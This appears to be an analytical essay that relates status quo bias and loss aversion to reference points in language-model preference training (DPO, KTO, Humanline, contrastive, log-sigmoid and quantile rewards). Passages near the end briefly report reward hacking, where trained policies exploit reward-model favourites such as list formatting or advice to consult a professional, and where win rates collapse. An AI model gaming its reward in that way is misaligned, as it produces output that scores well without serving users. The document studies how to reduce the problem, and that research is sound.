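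Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the 1988 questions with about 630 American adults recruited online. They estimated that the original tests had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size reported, which is low by current standards. The bias appeared again for the safety budget, the investments and the college jobs. It was strongest for the budget, where every option was chosen significantly more often as the status quo than as an alternative in both rounds of the study. There was little sign of it for car colour, although the 1988 study had found a significant effect for every colour in the four-option version. The experiments therefore support a status quo effect, but it varies a good deal with the decision, so 17% should not be treated as a general constant.

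### Why people stay put

Loss aversion is one possible explanation for status quo bias. If people take the current option as their reference point, giving up its advantages counts as a loss, which weighs more than gaining the advantages of the alternative. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found the bias in questions that mentioned no gains or losses, including the budget and the car colour, and concluded that loss aversion was consistent with the bias but was not its only cause.

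Switching costs are a more ordinary explanation. Moving house or learning a new system takes effort, and a person who stays put because the gain wouldn't be worth the effort isn't making a mistake. The 1988 questions excluded such costs or gave no reason to expect them, but respondents may have assumed them anyway. Xiao and colleagues note that changing the colour of a car on order only requires telling the dealer, while a new college job suggests moving house and making new friends. That would fit the weak result for the car and the stronger one for the jobs.

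Some people may stick with a choice because they never reconsider it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser examined a pension scheme for American teachers and academics, in which members divided their contributions between bonds and shares and could change the split each year for free. Only 28% of the members surveyed had ever changed it. Almost all knew that they could, but few could give a reason for leaving it alone, and only a third called their original choice an informed one. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because new members mostly chose much the same splits as existing members of the same age. The existing members may have been keeping a split they still liked.

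Inattention is less likely to explain the results of the recent experiments, because Xiao and colleagues made participants identify the status quo correctly before they could see the options. This ruled out careless reading, though it may also have drawn extra attention to the status quo.

People can also read a default as advice. Samuelson and Zeckhauser recognised that the budget question gave students very little information, so a student could reasonably suppose that somebody had picked the current split for a good reason. Xiao and colleagues also found the strongest effect on the budget question, as we would expect if people were reading the default as advice. That would make the preference a sensible inference from limited information. Telling participants that a coin toss had set the current split would test this directly, since a default chosen at random carries no advice.

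Outside the laboratory, these explanations are hard to separate. Xiao and colleagues recount a 1993 comparison by Johnson and colleagues of car insurance in two American states. In Pennsylvania, where drivers had a full right to sue unless they gave it up for a lower premium, 75% kept it. In New Jersey, where drivers had to pay more for the full right, 20% bought it. Loss aversion, inertia and trust in the state's choice of default would all produce a gap in that direction. So would regret, because people tend to blame themselves more for a bad result when they acted than when they left things alone.

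### Where reference points come from

Prospect theory doesn't specify the reference point. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman wrote that there was no formal theory of how people frame a choice before evaluating it. This is a serious gap, because a theorist who can choose the reference point after seeing the data can explain almost any decision. A $3,000 bonus is a gain relative to a worker's current wealth, but a $2,000 loss if the worker expected $5,000.

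The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that the reference point is what a person recently expected. In their model, the utility of an outcome c, given an expected outcome r, has two parts:

m(c) + μ( m(c) − m(r) )

The function m gives the ordinary value of an outcome, and μ adds a feeling of gain or loss, steeper for losses. If the person expected several possible outcomes, the model compares the actual outcome c with each one and weights the comparisons by probability. The model explains why a shoe seller doesn't feel a loss when selling a pair, because the seller expected to sell it. It also implies that plans can reinforce themselves. A shopper who planned to buy the shoes feels a loss on going home without them, and will pay more than a shopper who hadn't thought of buying.

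Expectations are hard to observe, and theorists have suggested other reference points. Aurélien Baillon, Han Bleichrodt and Vitalie Spinu compared several in an experiment published in 2020, with stakes of up to a week's salary. They fitted a model that let participants use different rules for setting their reference point, and found little support for expectations. The most common reference points were the status quo and the security level, which is the highest payment a participant could guarantee by choosing among the options. If one gamble pays $20 or $100 and another pays nothing or $150, the security level is $20, and getting nothing counts as a loss of $20.

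This is evidence against a general rule that expectations set the reference point when people choose between gambles on a list. It is weaker evidence about settings where people have had weeks to get used to an idea, because the participants had little time to form expectations about the gambles before choosing. People may well use different reference points in different settings. A test of loss aversion therefore also tests a guess about the reference point, and it can fail because that guess was wrong.

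### How the evidence for loss aversion has held up

*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues, 2020) repeated the choices from the 1979 paper with 4,098 participants in 19 countries, adjusting the amounts to local currencies. The 1979 paper had combined its questions into 13 contrasts to show departures from expected utility theory. Twelve of the 13 replicated, though some effects were smaller than in the original.

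The replication strongly supports the 1979 patterns, but loss aversion isn't among the six effects they cover. Those effects include overweighting small probabilities and reversing risk attitudes when gains become losses. A person could show both and still weigh a gain and a loss of the same size equally. The replication therefore supports reference dependence more directly than it supports loss aversion (λ above 1).

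*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This is below the 1992 estimate of 2.25 but well above 1. The Healthcare Economist blog post *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) reports lower figures from two earlier meta-analyses: 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, in a 2014 review of 33 studies of brand choice, and 1.31 in a 2018 review of 17 studies of gambles. If value is otherwise proportional to money and people weight both outcomes of a coin flip equally, these estimates imply that people need a possible gain of $131 to $196 to offset a possible loss of $100. These averages also combine people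 and situations that may differ greatly.

The marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker made a more basic criticism in 2018, arguing that much of the usual evidence confuses losing something with changing something. An owner who refuses to trade a mug for a pen avoids a loss, but also avoids doing anything. Inertia could therefore explain both the endowment effect and status quo bias, with no extra weight on losses. Gal had earlier tried to remove the confusion by having people actively choose between two options, such as a sure $0 and an even bet to win or lose a small sum. They showed no general tendency to avoid the bet. Gal and Rucker argued that loss aversion isn't a general principle, because losses sometimes have more impact than gains, sometimes less and sometimes the same.

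Itamar Simonson and Ran Kivetz replied that a tendency can depend on context and still be real and important. Kellen Mrkva and colleagues answered in 2020 with data from several large samples. People with more education or more knowledge of the thing at stake were less loss averse, but loss aversion didn't disappear.

On balance, there is good evidence that people are moderately loss averse on average in risky choices, but not that every loss feels twice as bad as an equal gain. Gal and Rucker's argument is strongest against the common circular reasoning that uses loss aversion to explain status quo bias and then cites status quo bias as proof of loss aversion. The 1988 and 2021 experiments show that people often stay with what they have, but not that they do so because losses hurt more.

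### Telling a bias from a sound preference

Choosing the status quo is not in itself evidence of bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested whether more people choose the same option when it is labeled the status quo than when it appears on a neutral list. This test needs a group that chooses without a status quo, such as newly hired employees. For many large questions, no such group exists. For example, nobody can judge neutrally whether humans would be better off with longer lives or greater intelligence, because everyone has grown up with current lifespans and levels of intelligence.

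The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed their reversal test for such cases in 2006. Suppose somebody believes that raising average human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. The test is to ask whether lowering it would also be bad. If they say yes, they are claiming that the current level is at least a local optimum, meaning that a move in either direction makes things worse. There are far more possible levels than optimal ones, so they need a reason to believe this. If they can't give one, they have grounds to suspect status quo bias.

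The reversal test shifts the burden of proof to people who defend the status quo, but it doesn't prove that they are biased. Bostrom and Ord accept several kinds of reason for keeping things as they are. Evolution may have adapted a trait to its surroundings, or people may have improved an institution by trial and error. Change may also be costly or risky in both directions. Someone who keeps a thermostat at 20 degrees because they dislike both 15 and 25 isn't necessarily biased. One objection is that people can so often give reasons like these that the test will rarely expose a bias. The reply is that the reasons can be checked. For example, if the only obstacle is a one-off transition cost, a large enough lasting benefit should outweigh it.

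Bostrom and Ord added a double reversal test to deal with transition costs and risk. In their example, a chemical in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a safe therapy would permanently raise it by just enough to cancel the effect. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the chemical disappears, and the therapy will now lift intelligence above the old level. Someone who would refuse to damage people's intelligence to restore the old level appears to accept that the higher level is better, and must then explain why a similar therapy would be wrong today, without the chemical. But the refusal could come from the same attachment to whatever exists at the time, or from a sensible objection to deliberate damage that doesn't depend on which level is best.

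A deeper objection is that a preference for what exists doesn't have to be justified by better consequences. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to preserve a valuable thing because it is that particular thing, even when they could replace it with something slightly more valuable. A university may reasonably decline to dissolve itself to make way for a slightly better one, and parents don't want to exchange their child for a more gifted one. In 2015, Jacob Nebel built on this idea to argue that some status quo preferences are rational. But this defence applies only to things that have value of their own. It doesn't justify keeping a pension split that began as a guess, and many of the choices in the experiments are closer to that case than to Cohen's.

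## Is the training reward a reference-dependent utility in the economists' sense?

Preference training resembles reference-dependent choice because the log-ratio reward measures each answer's change from a baseline. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh and colleagues go further, arguing that methods such as DPO succeed partly because their losses contain a model of how people value outcomes. The mathematics behind this claim is sound, but the paper's definition of such losses doesn't require loss aversion, and the "outcome" being valued is a change in a model's probabilities, which raters don't see.

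### The family of human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues define a family of losses that they call human-aware. Each has an implied reward r, which is the log-ratio of policy to reference model, sometimes multiplied by a scaling factor such as β. It also has a reference point z0, which is the average implied reward over some chosen set of answers, and a value function v that never decreases. The human value of an answer is then

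v( r(x, y) − z0 )

and the loss is a weighted average of these values over the training data, plus a constant.

The reference model is used to calculate the implied reward, and the reference point, z0, determines whether that reward counts as a gain or a loss. If the policy gives an answer a log probability of −40 nats and the reference model gives it −45, the implied reward is +5 nats. That is a gain of 3 if z0 is 2, and a loss of 3 if z0 is 8. Prospect theory needs only a reference point because its outcomes are already in dollars, whereas preference training also needs the reference model to calculate the reward that is compared with z0.

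DPO belongs to the family. Its reference point is the log-ratio reward of the rejected answer, and its value function is log σ. A chosen answer therefore counts as a gain even if training has made it less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability has fallen by a larger factor.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that PPO's clipped loss is a human-aware loss. Here the reference model is the policy just before the update, rather than the frozen SFT model, and the reference point is exactly zero. To get that zero, they average over a mixture of the old and new policies, weighted so that the log-ratios average to zero. The construction is valid, but it starts with the loss and then finds a reference point that fits. Prospect theory has the same weakness when a theorist picks the reference point after seeing the data.

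The definition is also broad enough to include any non-decreasing value function, even a straight line, which has neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity. Meeting it therefore isn't evidence that a loss resembles human valuation. The definition does exclude some methods, because a human-aware loss must take the same value whenever the policy and the reference model are identical, whichever model that is. SLiC, which widens the gap between the raw probabilities of the two answers, doesn't meet this requirement.

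Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether membership in the family matters by comparing two methods inside it with two outside it, on seven Pythia and Llama models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. The methods in the family did at least as well as the others at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. We can't conclude that the shared form caused the advantage, because there were only two methods on each side and they differed in many other ways.

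### How KTO sets its zero

KTO is a deliberate attempt to build a loss from prospect theory. With r as the plain log-ratio, the value of a labelled answer is

λD × σ( β(r − z0) ) if it is desirable

λU × σ( β(z0 − r) ) if it is undesirable

The loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is the weight for each answer's label (λD or λU) and v is the answer's value. The logistic function σ replaces Tversky and Kahneman's power curve, whose exponent made training numerically unstable. σ keeps the S shape, flattening for large gains and losses, and β controls how quickly it flattens.

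The reference point z0 is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers. With β at 0.1 and z0 at 2, a desirable answer with a log-ratio of 5 has a value of σ(0.3), or 0.57. If training then makes many kinds of answer more likely, raising this answer's log-ratio to 8 and z0 to 5, the value is still 0.57. The value increases only if training raises the desirable answer's log-ratio by more than it raises the average.

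This zero has a sensible economic reading. If the policy were the exact optimum of the standard objective, β(r − z0) would equal the answer's true reward minus the average true reward of the policy's answers, because the term that depends only on the prompt cancels. An answer would then count as a gain if it was better than the model's average answer to that prompt. This resembles Kőszegi and Rabin's proposal that people judge outcomes against what they recently expected, with a regular user's expectations as the reference point.

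In practice, KTO uses a much cruder estimate of the reference point z0. Sampling from the policy is slow, so the training code reuses the answers already in a small batch, pairing the second answer with the first prompt, the third answer with the second prompt, and so on. If the log-ratios of four such mismatched pairs are 3, −1, 2 and 0, the estimate of z0 is their average, 1, and every example in the batch shares it. If the average is negative, the code uses zero, since a KL divergence can't be negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matched answers because people often chose them for being especially good or bad, which gives them extreme log-ratios.

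Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO's estimate of the reference point, z0, is biased, but reply that people's reference points are biased too, since people overweight whatever they have seen recently. This doesn't show that people have the same bias as the estimate, which is calculated by pairing prompts with unrelated answers. A user has no expectations about how likely a model is to answer a question about tax with a recipe. When KTO follows SFT on the same desirable answers, the estimate soon approaches zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that developers can then skip it and fix z0 at zero.

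### What happens when parts of KTO are removed

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested these parts separately. They trained the SFT version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, for one pass over UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by AI. The table gives scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BBH (hard reasoning tasks). The last column gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline.

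| Training | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO with z0 fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO with DPO's value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| KTO with a straight-line value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| KTO without a reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 |

Fixing the reference point at zero lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH, but barely lowered them on AlpacaEval 2. Every GSM8K score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. If so, the 4-point drop amounts to eight questions and could be partly due to chance.

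The version without a reference model treats every answer as equally likely at the outset. It still has a reference point, because it compares an answer's log probability with the policy's average. It did better on BBH than the version with a reference model and no z0, but worse on the other two tests. Its results also depended on tuning the weight for desirable answers to 1.75, because a weight of 1.5 or 2.0 lowered its GSM8K and BBH scores by several points.

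The shape of the value function mattered more than either baseline. Replacing the S-shaped curve with DPO's, which keeps getting steeper as losses grow, removed most of KTO's advantage on all three tests. However, KTO did worse than DPO on TyDiQA, a question-answering test in several languages, scoring 31.2 compared with 36.5.

Prospect theory describes the S shape, but the shape might help for a statistical reason. With β at 0.1, a desirable answer 60 nats below the reference point influences a KTO update only about 1% as strongly as one at the reference point. DPO gives nearly its maximum weight to a pair with the same deficit. An answer so far from the policy's behaviour may have the wrong label, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO benefits from ignoring such cases. They add that KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. Neither effect depends on how people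 feel about gains and losses.

The S shape has also done well with images. In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) adapted KTO to the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-5 and found that the S-shaped value function worked best of the three they tried. They labelled an image desirable if anyone had preferred it at least once, which likely produced many doubtful labels. Their result therefore fits the noise explanation as well as the psychological one, and they say it is unclear whether the other assumptions of prospect theory apply.

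### Loss aversion in reverse

The experiments are evidence against the idea that KTO works because it matches human valuation. If that were why it worked, we might expect it to work best when losses weigh about twice as much as gains. By default, λD and λU are both 1 and the curve is symmetric around z0, so a gain and a loss of the same size have equal weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight on desirable examples be 1 to 1.5 times the total on undesirable ones.

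Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried a setting close to the human estimate of loss aversion, giving undesirable answers twice the weight of desirable ones (λD = 0.5, λU = 1). The GSM8K score fell from 53.5 to 47.0, and BBH fell from 52.6 to 30.5, well below its score before preference training. Doubling the weight on desirable answers also lowered the scores, to 43.0 on GSM8K and 45.3 on BBH. The researchers think these benchmarks reward producing a good answer more than avoiding a bad one, and expect that a task such as preventing toxic output might need more weight on undesirable answers.

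These weights are an imperfect test of loss aversion, because they depend on an answer's label and not on which side of the reference point it falls. A desirable answer keeps the weight λD even when its log-ratio is below z0. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave to future work a version that weights gains and losses directly. They also write that the value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from the way people judge text.

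### Humanline and the perception of probability

KTO borrows the value function of prospect theory but leaves out its decision weights, which describe how people overweight small probabilities. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds them to explain why online training, which uses fresh answers from the policy, usually beats offline training on a fixed dataset. In their account, how useful a model is to people depends on the answers they perceive it as likely to give, and fresh answers from the policy come closer to that perceived distribution than another model's answers do.

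Liu and colleagues extend the argument to clipping, which limits how far each token's probability ratio can influence an update, for example to a range of 0.8 to 1.2. Both PPO and a simpler relative, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), use it. Liu and colleagues start from a procedure that randomly discards tokens so that the rest follow human-weighted probabilities, and prove that clipping is a limiting case of a more general version of that procedure.

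The phrase "perceptual bias" overstates what the proof establishes. In the original procedure, one parameter comes from the human weighting curve and lies between 0 and 1. To reach clipping, the proof adds a second parameter and lets both grow without limit, until the random threshold becomes fixed. By then the first parameter exceeds 1, the top of the human range, and the limit can produce any of the usual clipping ranges. The theorem therefore connects two mathematical forms, but it doesn't show that the ranges developers use match anyone's perception.

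The practical method clips every token's log-ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5 nats before computing the loss. It also copies the policy's weights into the reference model every few steps, just before the next update, so that the reference model stays slightly behind the policy. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

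| Objective | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% |

The changes closed the gap for all three objectives. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, but updating it without the clipping did not match online training. The results were much worse when Liu and colleagues copied the weights every 1,024 steps, after the policy's update instead of before it. The source of the data still mattered. With Gemma-2-27B, the method reached 67.5% using answers from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, about level with online training at 66.5%, but only 56.3% using answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

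These results are useful for training, but they give little support to the psychological explanation. Nobody measured how people perceive the probabilities of a model's answers. Liu and colleagues assume that the curve found for money applies to these probabilities too, and they list this among their limitations. They chose the clipping range by its results, and nearby ranges performed about as well.

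The method also helped in mathematics, where a program checks the answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with new answers sampled 64 times less often than usual still matched one trained with online GRPO, with both solving 59.3% of the test problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception might matter even there because the reasoning is written in a human language. But no person's sense of probability affects whether an answer is correct. A simpler explanation is that clipping and a recent reference model keep training stable when the data are stale.

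### A penalty without a kink

Under loss aversion, a person won't accept an exchange that offers only a slight advantage, because the value curve has a kink at the reference point and is steeper on the loss side. A worker who counts losses double, for example, won't give up $5,000 of salary for a shorter commute unless they value the improvement at more than $10,000.

The KL penalty has no kink at the reference model. It is flat there, and close by it grows with the square of the distance. If the reference model splits two answers, A and B, 50–50, moving one percentage point towards A produces a KL divergence of about 0.0002 nats, and moving two points produces about 0.0008. The expected reward changes in proportion to the distance, so for a small enough move towards the answer with the higher reward, the gain outweighs the penalty. If β is 0.1 and A's reward is only 0.01 higher than B's,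 the optimal policy gives A 52.5% of the time. This raises the expected reward by 0.00025, with a penalty of 0.000125.

A penalty with a kink at the reference model would behave differently from the standard one. Suppose the objective subtracted 0.1 for each unit of probability moved away from the reference model. A reward difference of 0.01 would leave the policy unchanged, and any difference above 0.1 would move it all the way to the better answer. Noise in real training may hide the effect of a tiny reward difference, but under the standard objective even small differences move the policy away from the reference model.

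DPO's value function has no kink either, although it does weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Measured from a margin of zero, a loss of 0.1 weighs 1.05 times as much as a gain of 0.1. The ratio rises to 1.6 for gains and losses of 1, and to 6.3 for those of 5. In Tversky and Kahneman's formula, the ratio is the same at every size, with a median estimate of 2.25. DPO is therefore loss-averse for large changes, but only barely so near the reference point, where loss aversion does most to explain why people prefer the status quo.

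### Whose reference point is it?

In prospect theory, the reference point belongs to the person who experiences the outcome, whereas the log-ratio reward uses a model's log probability as its baseline. Suppose a rater reads an answer to which the policy gives a log probability of −40 nats. Replacing a reference model that gives the answer −45 with one that gives it −38 changes the log-ratio from +5 to −2, but it doesn't change the text or the rater's opinion of it.

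Ethayarajh and colleagues treat the log-ratio as a human outcome because, at the exact optimum, it equals the true reward apart from a scale and a term that depends only on the prompt. But an analyst would need that term to locate the point where a rater's losses end and gains begin, and comparisons can't determine it. A rater who finds both answers excellent can prefer A to B with the same probability as a rater who finds both useless. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a version of this point, showing that if the reference point stays fixed, two rewards can imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy but differ in how much value people get from the outputs.

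A label such as a thumbs-up could reveal more, because the person giving it is presumably comparing the answer with a standard of their own. For most of the KTO experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues instead split existing preference pairs, marking every chosen answer desirable and every rejected answer undesirable, which they call a naive assumption. When both answers in a pair were good, the method still treated the rejected one as a loss.

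To test directly whether raters judge answers against a reference point, researchers could show some raters a run of strong answers and others a run of weak ones, then ask both groups to label the same new answer. If the labels differed, the raters would have a reference point that depends on recent experience, and researchers could estimate it. Until someone connects such a measurement to the training loss, z0 is best understood as a setting that helps KTO train well.

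### Economic models with the same formula

Economists have other models that fit the KL penalty better than loss aversion does. Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, study a person who must make an effort to carry out a choice, and they subtract the cost of that effort from the payoff. One form of this control cost leads to the logit model, in which an option's probability is proportional to exp(payoff/cost). A related approach, in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013), measures the cost by relative entropy, which is another name for KL divergence. If the divergence starts from a set of default choice probabilities, the result is

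probability of an option ∝ default probability × exp(payoff/cost)

This is the formula for the optimal policy in preference training, with the reference model as the default and β as the cost. Suppose a distracted customer by default orders their usual lunch 80% of the time and a new dish 20% of the time, and the new dish is worth one unit more to them. They order the new dish 40% of the time if the cost is 1 and 65% if it is 0.5. Any difference in payoff changes the choice a little, as in preference training.

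In the formula, a default has less influence when the stakes are higher or the penalty for departing from it is smaller. The formula doesn't explain why a language model should have such a penalty. People find it tiring to override a habit, but a trained model uses no more computation to write an answer to which its reference model gave a low probability. The developer adds the penalty to the objective and chooses its size.

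Rational inattention gives a different reason for the same formula. In 2015, Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, considered a person who doesn't know the payoffs and can pay to learn about them. The cost is proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions the person would need to ask. The probability of choosing option i is then

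P(i) = P0(i) exp(v(i)/λ) / the sum of the same expression over all options

where v(i) is the true payoff, λ is now the cost of information, and P0(i) is the probability of choosing i before learning anything about the particular case. P0 has the position that the reference model has in preference training, but its origin is different. The person's own best strategy determines it, given their beliefs and the cost of information.

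A simplified version of Matějka and McKay's travel example illustrates this. The train's payoff is always 0.6. The bus's payoff is 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, with equal probability. With λ at 0.5, a traveller following the best strategy takes the bus on 31% of days, choosing it on about 50% of the days when it is fast and 12% of the days when it is slow. If the train's payoff rises to 0.75, the best strategy is to always take the train without checking the bus timetable, even though the bus would be better on half of all days.

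So rational inattention can produce real inertia by setting P0 for the bus to zero, in which case modest changes in payoff have no effect. A person in this model gives an option no weight only when investigating it isn't worth the effort. But a reference model gets its probabilities from pretraining and SFT, and a good answer may be rare under it just because few people wrote anything similar. Treating the reference model as a rational prior therefore assumes that its earlier training gave it suitable probabilities for the task, which the formula can't establish.

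A fixed default weight only approximates how even people respond to defaults. Under such a weight, making an option the default should multiply its odds of being chosen by the same factor however popular the option is. The totals that Samuelson and Zeckhauser reported in 1988 imply a factor of about 1.4 for an option that half of people choose from a neutral list, and about 3 for one that a tenth choose. Averaging over people with different tastes can distort these factors, so the totals don't rule out a fixed weight, but they are easier to explain if a minority of people keep the status quo whatever it is.

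Defaults can also affect the raters. Breitmoser (2016), in *Stochastic choice, systematic mistakes and preference estimation*, extends the logit model to account for how a choice is presented, including its default and the order of its options, and finds that ignoring them biases estimates of what people value. The Bradley-Terry model, a two-option logit, has no term for these effects. If raters tend to pick the answer they see first, or the one in a familiar style, and the comparisons don't balance this out, training treats the tendency as part of the reward. The reference model can't correct for this, because its probabilities reflect how often it would give an answer, not why a rater chose it.

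## What changes when answers are scored against the reference model's own answers?

In the methods described so far, the reference model supplies probabilities, but it can also supply answers. The developer samples answers from it, scores them with a reward model, and judges a new answer against them. The baseline is then the quality of the reference model's answers rather than the probability it assigns to the new one. The three designs below usually keep the KL penalty as well, so the reference model affects training in two ways.

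### Subtracting a baseline reward

The simplest design comes from Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*. Before reinforcement learning begins, they sample k answers to each prompt from the SFT model and score them. The contrastive reward for a new answer y is

r(x, y) − the average reward of the k baseline answers to x

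If the baseline answers to a prompt have an average reward of 3, a new answer with a reward of 4 scores +1. On an easier prompt where the baseline average is 6, the same reward scores −2.

Subtracting the average reward of the reference model's answers changes the sign of many rewards but not the optimal policy, because that average depends only on the prompt. Any benefit must come from easier optimisation, such as less noisy updates, or from another change made at the same time. Shen and colleagues also multiplied the contrastive reward by a factor that restored its running average to that of the original reward. If the original rewards average 4 and the contrastive ones average 1, the factor is 4. With the same KL penalty, this is equivalent to dividing β by 4, so part of the gain may come from a weaker penalty.

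Shen and colleagues trained Llama 7B using PPO with and without a contrastive reward. GPT-4 compared the results, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or called a tie. On 100 prompts testing harmlessness, the contrastive version beat ordinary PPO 32.4% of the time and lost 14.7%. On helpfulness, its lead grew from 2.9 points with one baseline answer per prompt to 18.5 with five. Some of the published percentages add up to more than 100, so these results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. With Mistral-7B, the contrastive reward cut the average success rate of attempts to elicit dangerous answers from 11.6% to 4.3%, but it made almost no difference on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation (6.90 compared with 6.88).

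The gains tended to be largest on prompts that the SFT model handled badly. This is a little surprising, because the paper's theoretical analysis, which assumes that every reward is 0 or 1, implies that the method gives difficult prompts less weight.

The baseline answers matter more when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of a large pool of answers, because subtracting a different average for each prompt changes which answers are kept. *Poolwise* (2026) tested this with helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. Using six Qwen answers per prompt as the baseline, instead of a set of twelve, lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.026 to 0.092 points. Using six Llama answers changed it by −0.035 to +0.044 points. These effects are small, and only two of the Qwen differences were clearly distinguishable from zero.

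### Diminishing returns

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, pass the difference through a curve:

u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) )

where r_ref(x) is the reward of a reference answer. They call an answer good if a rater would prefer it to the reference answer, which under the Bradley-Terry model has probability σ(r − r_ref). They want a policy that weights each answer's reference probability by its chance of being good, raised to the power 1/β. Comparing this with the formula for the optimal policy shows that the reward has to be the logarithm of that chance.

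An answer scores −2.13 if its original reward is 2 below the reference answer's, −0.69 if the two rewards are equal, and −0.13 if its reward is 2 above. The first 2-point increase in reward therefore adds 1.43 to the score, while the second adds only 0.57.

Economists use curves of this shape to describe diminishing returns and aversion to risk. Suppose one policy always matches the reference answer's reward, and another scores 2 above it half the time and 2 below it half the time. Their average original rewards are equal, but their average transformed rewards are −0.69 and −1.13. Training on the transformed reward therefore favours the consistent policy, and it favours improving a bad answer over improving a good one by the same amount. In prospect theory, sensitivity diminishes for losses as well as gains, whereas the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line with a slope of 1 far below the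 reference answer.

The effect is strongest among very good answers. Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference answer and another has a 99.9% chance. At β = 1, the original reward multiplies the odds of giving the second answer over the first by about 10, and the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 11 billion and 1.09. A reward model is unlikely to be accurate enough to justify the larger shifts.

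Unlike with the contrastive reward, the reference answer's reward affects the optimal policy here. If an answer's original reward rises from 1 to 3, its transformed reward rises by 0.26 when the reference answer has a reward of 0, and by 1.89 when it has a reward of 5. With a weak reference answer, further improvement soon adds little reward, while a very strong one leaves differences in the original reward almost unchanged. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the SFT model's rewards on each prompt, fitting the estimator to 64 sampled answers per prompt. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that".

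The experiments used PPO to train a small PaLM 2 model. At every distance from the SFT model, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the original reward, according to two separate evaluators. Models trained on the transformed reward also relied less on two tricks that the reward models scored highly: formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference reward without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from the algebra. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero made results worse.

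The transformation also changes how rewards for different qualities combine. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference answer on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their original rewards add up to the same total. If the two judgements are independent, adding the transformed rewards gives the logarithm of the chance of beating the reference answer on both qualities. That chance is 81% for the balanced answer and 45% for the other.

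A later comparison was less favourable to the log-sigmoid. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass over UltraFeedback and measured length-controlled win rates against its SFT version. With the original reward, the win rate collapsed to 0.1%. The log-sigmoid prevented the collapse but still lost narrowly to the SFT model, with a win rate of 47.6%, although it scored higher on MT-Bench (4.82 compared with 4.56). A plain sigmoid, σ(r − r_ref), which flattens in both directions, did best at 70.8%. Fu and colleagues argue that a bounded reward makes PPO more stable, and the log-sigmoid has no lower bound. They also found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate under the original reward, so a stronger penalty can provide some of the same protection.

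### Ranking an answer among the reference model's answers

The third design discards the size of the reward and keeps only its rank. The quantile reward is

q(x, y) = the share of the reference model's answers to x with a reward no higher than r(x, y)

Suppose five answers from a weak reference model have rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and five from a strong one have rewards of 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The table shows how the same new answers score against each set.

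| Reward of the new answer | Quantile under the weak reference | Quantile under the strong reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 6.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Neither reference reverses the order of the answers, but they create different incentives. Improving an answer from 6.5 to 10 adds nothing to its score under the weak reference and 0.6 under the strong one.

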